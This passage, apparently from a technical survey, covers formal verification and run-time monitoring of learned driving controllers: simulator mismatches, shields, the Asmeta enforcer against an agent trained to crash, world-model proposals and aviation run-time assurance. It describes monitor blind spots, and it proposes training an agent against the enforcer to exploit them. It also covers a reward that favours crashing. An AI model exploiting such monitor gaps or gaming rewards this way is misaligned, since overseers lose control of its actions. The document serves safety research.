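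For a particular application, how much the description can demand of the learned part depends first on whether the car can measure every term of the safety condition without relying on that part, and with what error. In the single-lane ABZ case it can, so the condition is definite enough for a monitor or a proof to check. If the car can't measure a term this way, as with "pedestrian", the team can derive the weakest assumption from its system model and count how often the network violates it on fresh, labelled sequences. A monitor that stops the car at every violation would be ruled out if violations occurred every few minutes, but might be acceptable if they occurred once a year.

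A team could plant wrong formulas, including some with reversed implications or missing cases, among its real ones and count how many its own signalling engineers or drivers catch from example runs in the time the project allows. If they miss a third of the planted errors, they have probably missed a similar share of the real ones, and more proofs won't reveal those.

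## Do the description, the formal model and the training simulator agree?

A team that writes a controller by hand has to keep the informal description and the formal model consistent. Training adds a third account, the simulator. The network learns how traffic behaves and what its own actions do from the simulator alone, while any proof about the network refers to the formal model. If the model and the simulator disagree, the proof assumes a different environment from the one the network was trained in, even if the proof and the training are each done well.

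In the highway case study, Prebet and colleagues proved that the written description is collision-free on a single lane, then tried to apply the result to networks trained in the simulator highway-env. They call the differences they found a model-to-simulation gap, by analogy with the drop in performance when a robot trained in simulation is used in the real world.

Their proof also covers traffic behind the ego car, and doesn't assume that the driver behind will brake. Suppose the top speed is 40 m/s. The ego car drives at 30 m/s and can count on accelerating at 4 m/s², while the car behind drives at 38 m/s and can accelerate at 5 m/s². To an observer moving at 40 m/s, both cars drift backwards until they reach top speed, the ego car by 10²/(2·4) = 12.5 m and the other by 2²/(2·5) = 0.4 m. The ego car can therefore escape if the gap is more than 12.5 − 0.4 = 12.1 m. The theorem prover KeYmaera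 X checks each part of the proof in under two minutes. Prebet and colleagues ran into difficulties when they looked at what the agents' actions do in the simulator.

### A "brake" command that speeds the car up

In the description, braking always slows the car unless it is already standing still. But the supplied agents used a simulator setting in which each action raises or lowers a reference speed in steps of 5 m/s, between 0 and 40 m/s, and a simple low-level controller then brings the car to that speed. If the car is driving at 10 m/s and the reference speed is 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the reference to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. Likewise, "faster" can slow the car when the reference is below its current speed.

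The supplied agents could learn to drive well with these actions, because they trained on the actions' actual effects in the simulator. A run-time monitor's formula, however, would be correct for the written description but wrong for the car it was controlling. The envelope's fallback is to brake, so a monitor that replaced an unsafe action with "brake" could have driven the car towards the vehicle ahead.

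Prebet and colleagues changed the simulator to match the description and trained new networks. They used a setting that controls acceleration directly, so the three actions mean full braking, no acceleration and full acceleration. Even this setting is easy to get wrong, because it is meant to take two numbers, the lowest and highest acceleration. If an engineer enters the three intended values, such as −5, 0 and 5, the simulator spaces the actions between the first two, and the car cannot speed up.

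### No crashes in testing, thousands in verification

The first new network had two layers of 256 units. Prebet and colleagues recorded no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs with ordinary traffic. They then used the VerSAILLE method to search for states in which a crash was still avoidable but the network output an action outside the envelope. For two cars, the search took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 counterexample regions.

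A counterexample doesn't always lead to a crash. The envelope is based on the worst that the car ahead can do, so an action outside it may still be safe if that car keeps driving normally. To find out how many counterexamples led to crashes, Prebet and colleagues ran simulations from representative inputs. They found 538 crashes with ordinary traffic, all of which the ego car could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

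They also compared the network alone with two protected versions, in 1,000 runs per combination. Every run started from a state in which the ego car could still avoid a crash. In the emergency-braking runs, the ego car's own brakes delivered only the guaranteed minimum rate.

| Car ahead | Network alone | Monitor with fallback | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Reward 17.63, no crashes | Reward 16.72, no crashes | Reward 17.63, no crashes |
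| Emergency braking | Reward 5.44, 996 crashes | Reward 16.47, no crashes | Reward 16.47, no crashes |

In ordinary traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5 per cent, while the shield did not reduce it. The shielded car idled in 6.3 per cent of time steps, whereas the monitored car never idled. When the car ahead braked hard, both the monitor and the shield prevented every crash and roughly tripled the reward.

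The way the simulator generates traffic helps explain the 996 crashes. It controls the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers developed to study congestion. Cars driven by this model rarely brake hard, so the network had almost no chance to learn about emergency stops. The network had also learned that its own brakes always work at full strength, although the description guarantees only a weaker minimum. Prebet and colleagues suspect that training also covered too few starting positions, since the verifier found many others that lead to crashes even in ordinary traffic.

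The monitor and the shield performed strongly in tests, but the no-collision theorem applies to the written description, which the simulator doesn't follow. In early experiments the simulator differed from the model so often that the shield's usual check on its surroundings would have switched the shield off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore simplified the check so that it tests only whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They also had to loosen the check's speed limits, because the simulator occasionally produces speeds below zero or above the maximum.

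### Training on harder traffic

For their next network, Prebet and colleagues changed the training to include the missing situations. They started 80 per cent of the runs in states that satisfy the invariant. In each control cycle, a car had a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop, after which it kept braking. They trained for up to 40,000 steps instead of 20,000 and kept the best version, which appeared after 22,000. They also cut the network to two layers of 16 units to make it easier to verify.

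In 1,000 test runs with emergency braking, this small network had no crashes and an average reward of 16.08, almost as high as that of the large network with a shield. But the verifier found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes with ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking.

These totals don't show that the small network is worse than the large one, because the new search covered situations with two to five cars instead of only two. Regions also vary in size, so their number is a poor measure of how often a car would enter one. For this search, Prebet and colleagues assumed that each additional car ahead is faster than the one behind it, which excludes a queue building up further along the road. To make the task easier, they also set the ego car's guaranteed braking equal to the hardest braking, at 5 m/s². This moved the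 model closer to the simulator and further from the description, which allows for weaker brakes.

The 1,000 clean runs and the thousands of crashes are compatible because they come from different starting points. The test runs started from the simulator's traffic, whereas the verifier searched every state the invariant allows. Better training made the network safe in the situations it was likely to meet in the simulator, but it still chose the wrong action in many others.

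### Crashes caused by the simulator's arithmetic

The network could not have prevented some of the new crashes. Prebet and colleagues reran the crashes with the ego car braking as hard as possible, and it still crashed in 181 cases with ordinary traffic and 40 with emergency braking. Their theorem rules out these crashes, since each run started from a position where braking is safe.

The cause was the way the simulator calculates motion in short time steps. In the simplest version of this method, Euler integration, each car travels at its current speed for the whole step and changes speed only at the end, so a braking car goes slightly too far in every step.

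For example, suppose the ego car drives at 30 m/s, the car ahead drives at 10 m/s, and both brake at 5 m/s² when the gap is 80.5 m.

| Calculation | Ego car's braking distance | Front car's braking distance | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 90 m | 10 m | 0.5 m |
| 100 steps per second | 90.15 m | 10.05 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 steps per second | 91.5 m | 10.5 m | −0.5 m, a crash |

The faster car gains more false distance, enough at ten steps per second to cause a collision. Prebet and colleagues call these Euler crashes. Finer steps eliminate the crashes under full braking, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remain.

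The effect is small, but it matters in a workflow that uses simulation as evidence. In these states, training would penalize the network for braking when braking is the right choice. The simulator can also make the opposite error and miss a narrow collision, because a car that accelerates from 30 m/s at 5 m/s² covers 32.5 m in a second but only 32.25 m in the ten-step calculation.

### Which account should change?

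When a proof fails in the ordinary workflow, engineers correct the model or the description. With a trained controller, the fault may also be in the simulator or in the situations chosen for training. The highway study had faults of all these kinds, and each kind required a different response.

| Finding | Where the accounts differ | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake" can speed the car up | Description and simulator | Change the simulator setting and retrain |
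| Other cars hardly ever brake hard | Description and training traffic | Add emergency stops to training |
| Training starts in too few situations | Invariant and training traffic | Start most runs inside the invariant |
| Ego car's brakes always deliver full power | Description and simulator | Assume full power in the second verification |
| Full braking still leads to a crash | Model and simulator arithmetic | Repeat the run with finer steps |
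| Speeds fall outside the stated limits | Model and simulator | Loosen the shield's check |

An engineer with a new counterexample can narrow down the cause by replaying it. If the car crashes even under full braking, but no longer does when the simulation uses finer steps, the simulator is at fault. If braking would have prevented the crash and the network didn't brake, the engineer can then check whether training included similar situations.

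The model may also allow situations that rarely arise. Two cars at 40 m/s with a gap of one metre satisfy the invariant if their brakes are equally strong, because they could still stop without touching. A network that idles there produces a valid counterexample, but a car that had always kept its distance would be unlikely to get into that position. The engineers can exclude such states from the invariant, but they then have to prove the stronger claim that the network always keeps the cars within the smaller set.

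Favoring the description also needs a reason. Prebet and colleagues ask whether they were right to change the network's actions or should have built a different formal model. They justify their choice with the case study's specification document, but add that such a document may not always exist. Bombarda and colleagues, working on the same case, treated the simulator as authoritative and read its code to fill gaps in the description.

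Both choices are reasonable for a case study with no physical car. For a real product, the right choice depends on how the vehicle behaves. Engineers could set the reference speed to 20 m/s, drive at 10 m/s, send "brake" and measure what happens. If the car accelerated, the description would be wrong, and a network trained and verified to match it would be dangerous despite its proof. The formal model would then need the reference speed as an extra variable. The safe distance would also have to increase, because only the third "brake" command would bring the reference speed below 10 m/s.

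### Checking the environment and the rewards before training

Prebet and colleagues found most of these problems after training a network. Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, proposes looking for similar problems before training. Gu's tool converts a traffic scenario from the driving toolset CommonRoad into a model for UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing. Engineers can then ask four questions about the environment.

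| Check | What to do if the result is bad |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that a value in the software differs too much from the physical value? | Use more precise numbers or read the sensors more often |
| Does any path avoid collisions and stay on the road? | Don't train yet; decide more often or add actions |
| Does any such path also reach the destination in time? | As above, or extend the time limit |
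| Can the car stay safe whatever the modelled traffic does? | Decide more often or change what the car can do |

The first check comes before the others because the others rely on the software's rounded, periodic readings. If a car crosses a junction at 10 m/s and the sensors take a reading every two seconds, the car moves 20 m between readings. Two vehicles could pass through each other without overlapping in any reading. A model checker that uses only the readings would classify that path as safe.

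Gu tested this on a left turn with one other moving vehicle. The tool computed a shield from the model, and Gu then simulated the shielded car 100 times in each of three settings. When the software kept only one digit after the decimal point, the car sometimes came within the distance of the other vehicle that Gu counts as unsafe. The same happened with four digits when the car read its sensors half as often. With four digits and the more frequent readings, the car stayed outside that distance in all 100 runs. Like the Euler crashes, the failures came from approximating continuous motion too coarsely, but here an engineer could find and fix them before training.

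Gu also applies model checking to the rewards, which usually combine several aims. In one of Gu's examples, a permanent obstacle blocks the only route to the destination, and the agent loses reward while it waits. Suppose it loses 1 point for each second of waiting and 100 points for a collision, which ends the run. If more than 100 seconds remain, crashing immediately loses fewer points than waiting, so training will favour the crash even though nobody specified that preference.

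To make such effects visible, Gu writes the rewards as an automaton with separate totals for safety, progress and comfort. In normal driving, all three rise by 1 per unit of time. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton moves to an unsafe state in which the safety total falls and the other two stop rising. UPPAAL can check that the automaton enters this state whenever it should, and that the weighted sum of the totals is never positive there. The second property is meant to stop progress from making up for danger.

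That property is stricter than it looks. If the totals simply accumulate at the rates in Gu's example, each is 50 after 50 units of normal driving. One unit after the car gets too close, their equally weighted sum is still 149, so the property fails. The designer can respond by making the penalty much larger or resetting the totals. Gu reports that reward automata greatly improve learning, especially with several objectives.

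These checks would not have found every problem in the highway study. In Gu's model, other vehicles follow trajectories fixed in advance. A scenario without emergency stops could therefore pass all four checks, and the network would never learn about emergency stops. The time needed to compute a safe strategy also grows exponentially with the length of the scenario.

Checking against the description requires extra questions drawn from its sentences. For the highway, a team could ask whether the speed ever rises after a "brake" command, and whether the car ahead ever brakes at its maximum rate. The team could test the first in the simulator in seconds and check the second just by counting hard stops in the training traffic. It could keep both checks as validation obligations and repeat them whenever the simulator changes.

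### World models for AI in general

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems of all kinds, including very capable ones. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in that model. In the highway example, the world model would be the two-car model, the specification would be the no-collision rule, and the verifier would be the theorem prover together with the network verifier. As with a control envelope, the AI itself can remain a black box.

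The evidence can be a proof that nothing bad can happen, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit which becomes reliable with enough computation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where nobody can assign probabilities, for example to what a person will do, the model can specify a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier then has to show safety for all of them. Prebet and colleagues model the other car this way, allowing any acceleration within its limits.

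Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A trained generator of causal models, which people can test against their own |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics |
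| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

They expect models that engineers write by hand, as for some aircraft and cars, to reach level 4 or 5. The highway study suggests a more cautious rating. Its formal model is handwritten and its safety proof is complete, but nobody has proved that the model is a sound simplification of a real car.

For complex environments such as an economy, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that machine learning will have to produce the world model. Like a simulator, a learned model can predict well on average and still leave out the rare events on which safety depends. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that such a model is safe. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes turning learned dynamics into verifiable predictions as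 an open engineering challenge, and warns that realistic simulations can lead operators to trust wrong predictions.

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA that runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for releasing powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general models were improving so fast that many of the required abilities would soon exist anyway.

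The programme has since moved further from its first plan. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, also considers international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has dropped a planned second call for applications that control physical systems, but existing projects will run to completion. The programme's main applications are now in cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Control systems with a monitor and a backup controller remain a possible later application.

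ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. The change also moves the programme into an area where world models are easier to write. People designed programming languages and processors to follow rules, so a model of them can be nearly complete, whereas there is no comparable set of rules for traffic, weather or human bodies.

### The objection that no adequate world model exists

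Critics of guaranteed safe AI consider this difference decisive. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting state of the world, which would be very hard to get. Dickson gives the example of the Mars lander Perseverance, whose software came with guarantees about its internal design, but they didn't cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposed proofs would need models of biology far beyond the state of the art.

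Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a car that makes one decision per second, an error probability of one in ten thousand guarantees only a 70 per cent chance of a safe hour. To guarantee 99 per cent, somebody would have to justify an error probability of about three in a million.

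They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI's predictions might exist only in its weights, which would put the world model at level 1, where people can't audit it. Their remaining argument is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The highway study supports this. Prebet and colleagues could tell that "brake" meant two different things because they had written down what it was supposed to mean.

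*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, adds that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it includes everything that can really happen. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature. If reality deviates from the model anyway, a run-time monitor can detect this and hand control to a backup system.

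Every guarantee here depends on a model, and run-time monitoring checks whether that model still applies. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes such monitoring in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but goes too far in saying it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. A more practical difficulty, suggested by the loosened shield check in the highway study, is that a monitor protects a system well only if the model is already right in nearly all situations.

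It is harder to build a model that includes everything that may happen and still permits the AI to do something useful. This is possible for a car, because tyres and engines limit what the vehicle ahead can do in the next second. Another commenter asks how anyone would construct such a model of human psychology, for an AI that might manipulate the people it talks to. For conversations, nobody has proposed limits on how people may respond that are both true and tight enough to let the AI speak.

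## What run-time checks achieve in practice, and what they cost

Bombarda and colleagues measured how often a run-time monitor steps in on the ABZ highway and how well the car drives when it does, neither of which a safety proof for the monitor establishes. They placed a checker, which they call an enforcer, between the supplied agents and the simulated car. In each cycle, the enforcer receives the observations and the agent's chosen action, and returns the action the car carries out.

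The enforcer is an Abstract State Machine, a formal model made of conditional rules. Bombarda and colleagues wrote it with the Asmeta tool set and ran the model itself alongside the simulator. The enforcer uses four rules.

| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Super safe | The gap is no larger than a car at top speed would need behind a stationary one | Slower |
| Safe | The gap is no larger than the current RSS distance | Slower |
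| Fast | The gap is well above the RSS distance, for example by 70 per cent | Faster |
| Keep right | No car ahead is in view in the next lane to the right | Move right |

On the single-lane road, the experiments tested "super safe" alone, "safe" alone, and "safe" with "fast". On a three-lane road, they combined "safe", "fast" and "keep right". The base agent and the adversarial agent each ran with and without enforcement, at one and at two decisions per second. Each of the 24 resulting configurations had 50 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds.

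| Agent and road | Crashes without enforcement | Crashes with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Base, single lane | 0 of 100 runs | 0 of 300 runs |
| Base, three lanes | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Adversarial, single lane | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Adversarial, three lanes | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Total | 210 of 400 | 1 of 800 |

Before these runs, Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to verify that the enforcer follows its rules, for example that it always outputs "slower" when the gap is below the safe distance. They didn't prove that the car never crashes. "Slower" only lowers the car's reference speed, so the car may brake less than the RSS formula assumes. The simulator's other cars also rarely brake hard, so the result is strong evidence about ordinary simulated traffic but much weaker evidence about emergencies.

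### The one crash

The crash happened on the three-lane road, with the adversarial agent making one decision per second. The ego car observes only the four nearest vehicles ahead, across all lanes. If all four are in other lanes, the enforcer detects no car in the ego car's lane and stays inactive. In this run, the ego car observed the car ahead in its lane only while overtaking a vehicle in another lane, and by then a one-second reaction time was too long.

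At two decisions per second, the car did not crash in 50 runs, or in 50 more that Bombarda and colleagues added as a check. They accept that rare failures may remain. The 100 runs are weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because if the crash rate had stayed at one in 50, there would still be a 13 per cent chance of no crash in 100 runs. Faster decisions also do not remove the blind spot; they only give the car more time once the hidden vehicle appears.

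### What it means to stop an agent that was trained to crash

The adversarial agent crashed in all 200 of its unprotected runs and in one of its 400 protected runs. This is good evidence for the run-time approach's main claim, that engineers can make a controller safe without trusting it or knowing what its training rewarded.

This test is weaker than it sounds, though, because the agent learned to crash a car that had no enforcer and so had no chance to learn the enforcer's weaknesses. On the single-lane road, the agent only accelerates, which is the easiest kind of attack to block. The enforcer stays inactive until a lane change is complete, and it checks only for cars ahead, so "keep right" can move the ego car into the path of a faster car coming from behind. A harder test would train an agent with the enforcer in place and reward it for crashes.

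### Fewer interventions can cost more

The drawback of run-time checks is clearest on the single-lane road. The figures below show the average distance travelled in 100 seconds, at one decision per second, and the share of the agent's actions that the enforcer changed.

| Agent | Enforcement | Distance | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.97 km | |
| Base | Super safe | 0.08 km | 15% |
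| Base | Safe | 0.89 km | 21% |
| Base | Safe and fast | 1.44 km | 40% |
| Adversarial | None (always crashes) | 0.08 km | |
| Adversarial | Super safe | 1.34 km | 63% |
| Adversarial | Safe | 1.47 km | 51% |
| Adversarial | Safe and fast | 1.47 km | 51% |

For the base agent, the rule that intervened least reduced the distance travelled by far the most. Suppose the top speed is 40 m/s and, as in the earlier example, acceleration and braking are 5 m/s². The "super safe" distance is then 40 + 2.5 + 45²/10 = 245 m, which is further than the car can detect, so the enforcer brakes whenever any car is in range. The car ahead soon drives out of range and the enforcer stops intervening, but the base agent then slows to a stop on the empty road. The adversarial agent lost little distance under the same rule because it speeds up again when the road is clear. The base agent's loss therefore came partly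 from its own poor handling of an empty road, a situation the rule kept putting it in.

Training the agent with the check in place might help, since it would practice in the situations the check creates. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues compared agents that learned with and without a shield in six simulated tasks, and found that a shield can make learning much faster. They could also phase out an overly cautious shield after training and keep the better performance, though without the guarantee. Bombarda and colleagues used the agents as supplied and mention retraining as possible future work.

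The percentages also mix two kinds of intervention. With "safe" alone, every change is a command to slow down, so the 21 per cent is all for safety. Adding "fast" raises the figure to 40 per cent, and most of the increase presumably comes from commands for a hesitant agent to speed up. The split isn't exact, because a faster car also closes in on traffic more often. The extra rule changed nothing for the adversarial agent, which does not need commands to speed up. On three lanes the enforcer changed about half of both agents' actions, but that figure is a poor measure of danger because it includes moves to the right that are only for good driving.

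Even the 21 per cent overstates how often the agent needed correcting. The unprotected base agent never crashed on the single lane, so there is no evidence that any of those commands prevented a crash, although some would have mattered if the car ahead had braked hard. The "safe" rule is also stricter than a control envelope, which in the earlier example would have let the car idle at gaps of 30 to 65 m instead of braking.

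Faster decisions made the check less disruptive, because a shorter response time means a shorter safe distance. At two decisions per second, the "safe" rule changed 16 per cent of the base agent's actions instead of 21 per cent, and the loss of distance fell from 8 per cent to 1 per cent. Computing time was not an obstacle. In the slowest configuration, the enforcer added an average of about 6 seconds per run, or about 30 milliseconds per decision, including a web request to the program that executes the model. These are averages, and a guarantee would have to be based on the longest delay.

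### What is left for the network to do

With "safe" and "fast" both active, the network controls little while a car is in view. If the safe distance is 65 m and "fast" applies at 70 per cent above it, the enforcer commands "slower" up to 65 m and "faster" beyond 110.5 m. The network's own choice takes effect only between those two distances.

On the single lane, the adversarial agent always outputs the command to accelerate, so one line of code could replace it. Under the "safe" rule it covers 1.47 km, while the base agent, which was trained to drive well, covers 0.89 km. Measured by distance on this road, the trained agent with the rule therefore does worse than a constant command to accelerate with the same rule.

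The ride would be unpleasant, however. In each of the 50 runs the enforcer changed exactly 51 of the adversarial agent's 100 actions, and at two decisions per second it changed 101 of 200. This regularity suggests the car was alternating between the agent's "faster" and the enforcer's "slower". A better agent would choose a speed and hold it, but distance and crash counts don't measure how steadily the car drives.

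On three lanes, how much the car keeps right under enforcement still depends on the learned agent. Both agents travel roughly 2 km, but the base agent, which received rewards for keeping right, drives 1.34 km of it in the right-hand lane and the adversarial agent only 0.83 km. Without the enforcer, the base agent drives 1.79 km in that lane. The enforcer's "keep right" rule moves the car only when the lane is completely free, so it partly undoes the agent's learned preference for the right-hand lane.

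A shield that takes the network's best-ranked safe action should leave more of the driving to the network. The online model-checking shield by Duong Dinh Tran and colleagues works this way. They tested it with several agents on a single-lane and a three-lane highway. FOMAAD reports that the shield effectively prevented collisions and kept the cars closer to the two-second rule, but made driving slightly less efficient. The summary describes these results in words and gives no crash counts, so the shield can't be ranked against the Asmeta enforcer. The team also recorded how often the shield approved the agent's requests to speed up and to move right. This measure is worth copying because it shows what kind of driving the shield suppresses, which a single intervention rate doesn't show.

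### A check that has saved pilots

The best-known run-time check in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), runs in the background on fighter aircraft and can override the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it predicts the flight path from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

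Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy was about to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel's F-16s will get it soon, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

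The main difference between Auto GCAS and the Asmeta enforcer is that Auto GCAS rarely acts. One of its design requirements, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, is that it activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Pilots would hardly tolerate a system that changed half of their inputs. Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because terrain doesn't move and is mapped in advance, whereas a car ahead can brake at any time.

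The public evidence for Auto GCAS comes from flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight tests, some of them over the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. The number of saves is persuasive too, but a full assessment would also need to count the crashes that still happened and the unnecessary recoveries.

Learned controllers are now flying similar aircraft. In July 2026 the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA were testing F-16s modified so that AI agents can fly them. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, describes the tests as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that a person supervises the agent and can step in, so the roles are reversed and the human is the fallback.

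### The aviation standard for run-time assurance

Engineers who want to certify such an arrangement can follow F3269, which the standards body ASTM first published in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It applies to any "complex function" that hasn't gone through accepted design assurance, including machine learning and bought-in software whose source code is unavailable. Its first worked example is Auto GCAS, with the pilot as the unassured function, and another is an autopilot that uses machine learning.

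The ASTM architecture closely resembles Simplex. An input manager checks the data, a safety monitor detects unsafe behavior, and a switch passes control to the fallback, which ASTM calls a recovery function. Only the monitor can trigger the switch. Auto GCAS also lets the pilot override it, but a learned controller should not have that ability.

The most useful idea in the standard is coverage. The designer works out all the states in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and all the states in which some fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The system is covered only where both are true:

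coverage = states with a working monitor ∩ states with a working fallback

The designer must ensure that the run-time system is used only inside this set. According to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues who worked on the revision, if there is a gap, the designer either develops another monitor or fallback, or forbids operation there.

The Asmeta crash happened in a state the monitor doesn't cover. When four vehicles are in other lanes, a car ahead in the ego lane can be missing from the observation, and the enforcer then treated the road as empty. A designer who followed F3269 would have had to find this case during design and then add a sensor, change the rule or keep the car out of such traffic.

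ASTM also says that the designer should set the monitor's threshold to keep false alarms at an acceptable rate, which the specification has to state, and should prevent frequent switching back and forth ("chattering"). The protected adversarial agent would do badly on both counts. ASTM also warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed function. An agent trained to crash is a good test of an enforcer, but adding the enforcer doesn't make the agent suitable for a product.

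Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the assurance level that the protected function would have needed. If a failure could be catastrophic, all three need level A. This suggests a way around the planned aviation rules for machine learning, which stop at level C, because the safety claim would no longer depend on the network. It works only if the authority accepts that reasoning. ASTM noted in 2021 that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

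### When there is no safe fallback

Coverage can fail because no action can avert the danger the monitor detects. Suppose the ego car is driving at 30 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and a stationary car appears 50 m ahead. It needs 90 m to stop, so every action ends in a crash. Carr and colleagues point out that a shield built only to avoid bad states can block all actions. The list of safe actions would be empty here, but the choice still matters, because braking at once reduces the impact speed to √(30² − 2·5·50) = 20 m/s, which gives the crash less than half the energy of one at full speed.

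Designers therefore need a rule to limit the damage in states outside the safe region, where the guarantee no longer holds. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a fixed action such as braking or landing, or whichever action carries the least risk.

It is better to find states with no safe action before deployment. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) check offline whether the requirements are realizable, meaning that a safe action exists whatever the environment does. If the check fails, the engineers have to revise the requirements. The German Aerospace Center did something similar for an unmanned cargo aircraft that Nagarajan and colleagues describe. No manoeuvre can guarantee that a faulty aircraft lands intact, but the safety requirement is only to protect people on the ground. The aircraft keeps to unpopulated areas, and if it crosses the boundary, the run-time system ends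 the flight as the safe fallback, even though the aircraft is lost.

Many designs fall back on a person instead. The machine-learning autopilot in F3269 relies first on an automatic recovery function, then on the pilot. A person is versatile but slow. If a driver needs three seconds to take over at 30 m/s, the car travels 90 m in that time, so the monitor has to raise the alarm that much earlier. ASTM requires designers to account for the whole delay, from sensor input to the end of the recovery.

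### What sensing errors do to the guarantee

Engineers can allow for an error of known size with a safety margin, but an object that the sensors miss is harder to handle. ASTM's input manager has to check that values are in a plausible range and consistent with each other. These checks catch a compass reading of 400 degrees, but a list of four real cars that omits a fifth passes all of them.

Carr and colleagues deal with hidden facts by tracking every state the system could be in, given what it has observed and done so far. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of those states. The guarantee depends on the model including every transition that can happen. If the model leaves some out, a shield with the same hard guarantee is generally impossible.

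The same reasoning would close the gap in the Asmeta enforcer. The interface reports the four nearest vehicles ahead, so any car it omits must be at least as far away as the fourth. When the ego car's lane looks empty, the enforcer could assume there is a car in it at that distance. This is safe but very cautious. If the unseen car might be stationary, the ego car in the earlier example, travelling at 30 m/s, needs a gap of 155 m before it may accelerate, and in dense traffic the fourth vehicle will usually be closer than that. A sensor that always reports the nearest car in the ego lane would make most of this caution unnecessary.

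The history of Auto GCAS suggests that sensing can be the main obstacle even when the check works. The ground version needs only GPS and a terrain map. Its designers also built a version that prevents collisions between aircraft, and demonstrated it in flight tests in 2017. When AFRL described the project ahead of further tests planned for 2022, the program was ready for use, but the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for sharing their positions.

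### What evidence would settle whether the checks suffice

For a particular vehicle, the most informative experiment would be to train an agent to cause crashes while the enforcer is running, then sort the crashes by whether they fall inside the declared coverage. A crash inside the coverage means that the model, the sensors or the code are wrong, and the designers have to withdraw the safety claim until they find out which. If all the crashes fall outside, the checks work as promised, and the next step is to measure how often the vehicle leaves the coverage in service. If that happens once in 1,000 hours and one such case in ten ends in a crash, the vehicle will crash about once in 10,000 hours, however good the proof is.

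Engineers could test the assumptions and the calculated margin without any knowledge of the network. They could measure how often an assumption fails by logging each failure, for instance when a car appears closer than the sensors should have allowed. They could also cause failures on purpose, by hiding the car ahead, delaying decisions or shifting the readings, and see whether the first crash comes where the calculated margin runs out.

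A simple comparison would show whether the network is worth having. The team could replace the network with a controller that always chooses "faster", keep the enforcer, and compare distance, comfort and interventions. The adversarial agent has already acted as such a controller on the single-lane ABZ road, and it went further than the trained driver.

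## What can testing establish when only inputs and outputs are visible?

A carmaker that buys a driving network whose weights are hidden can only feed it observations, record its actions, and count how often the car fails.

### What a clean record proves

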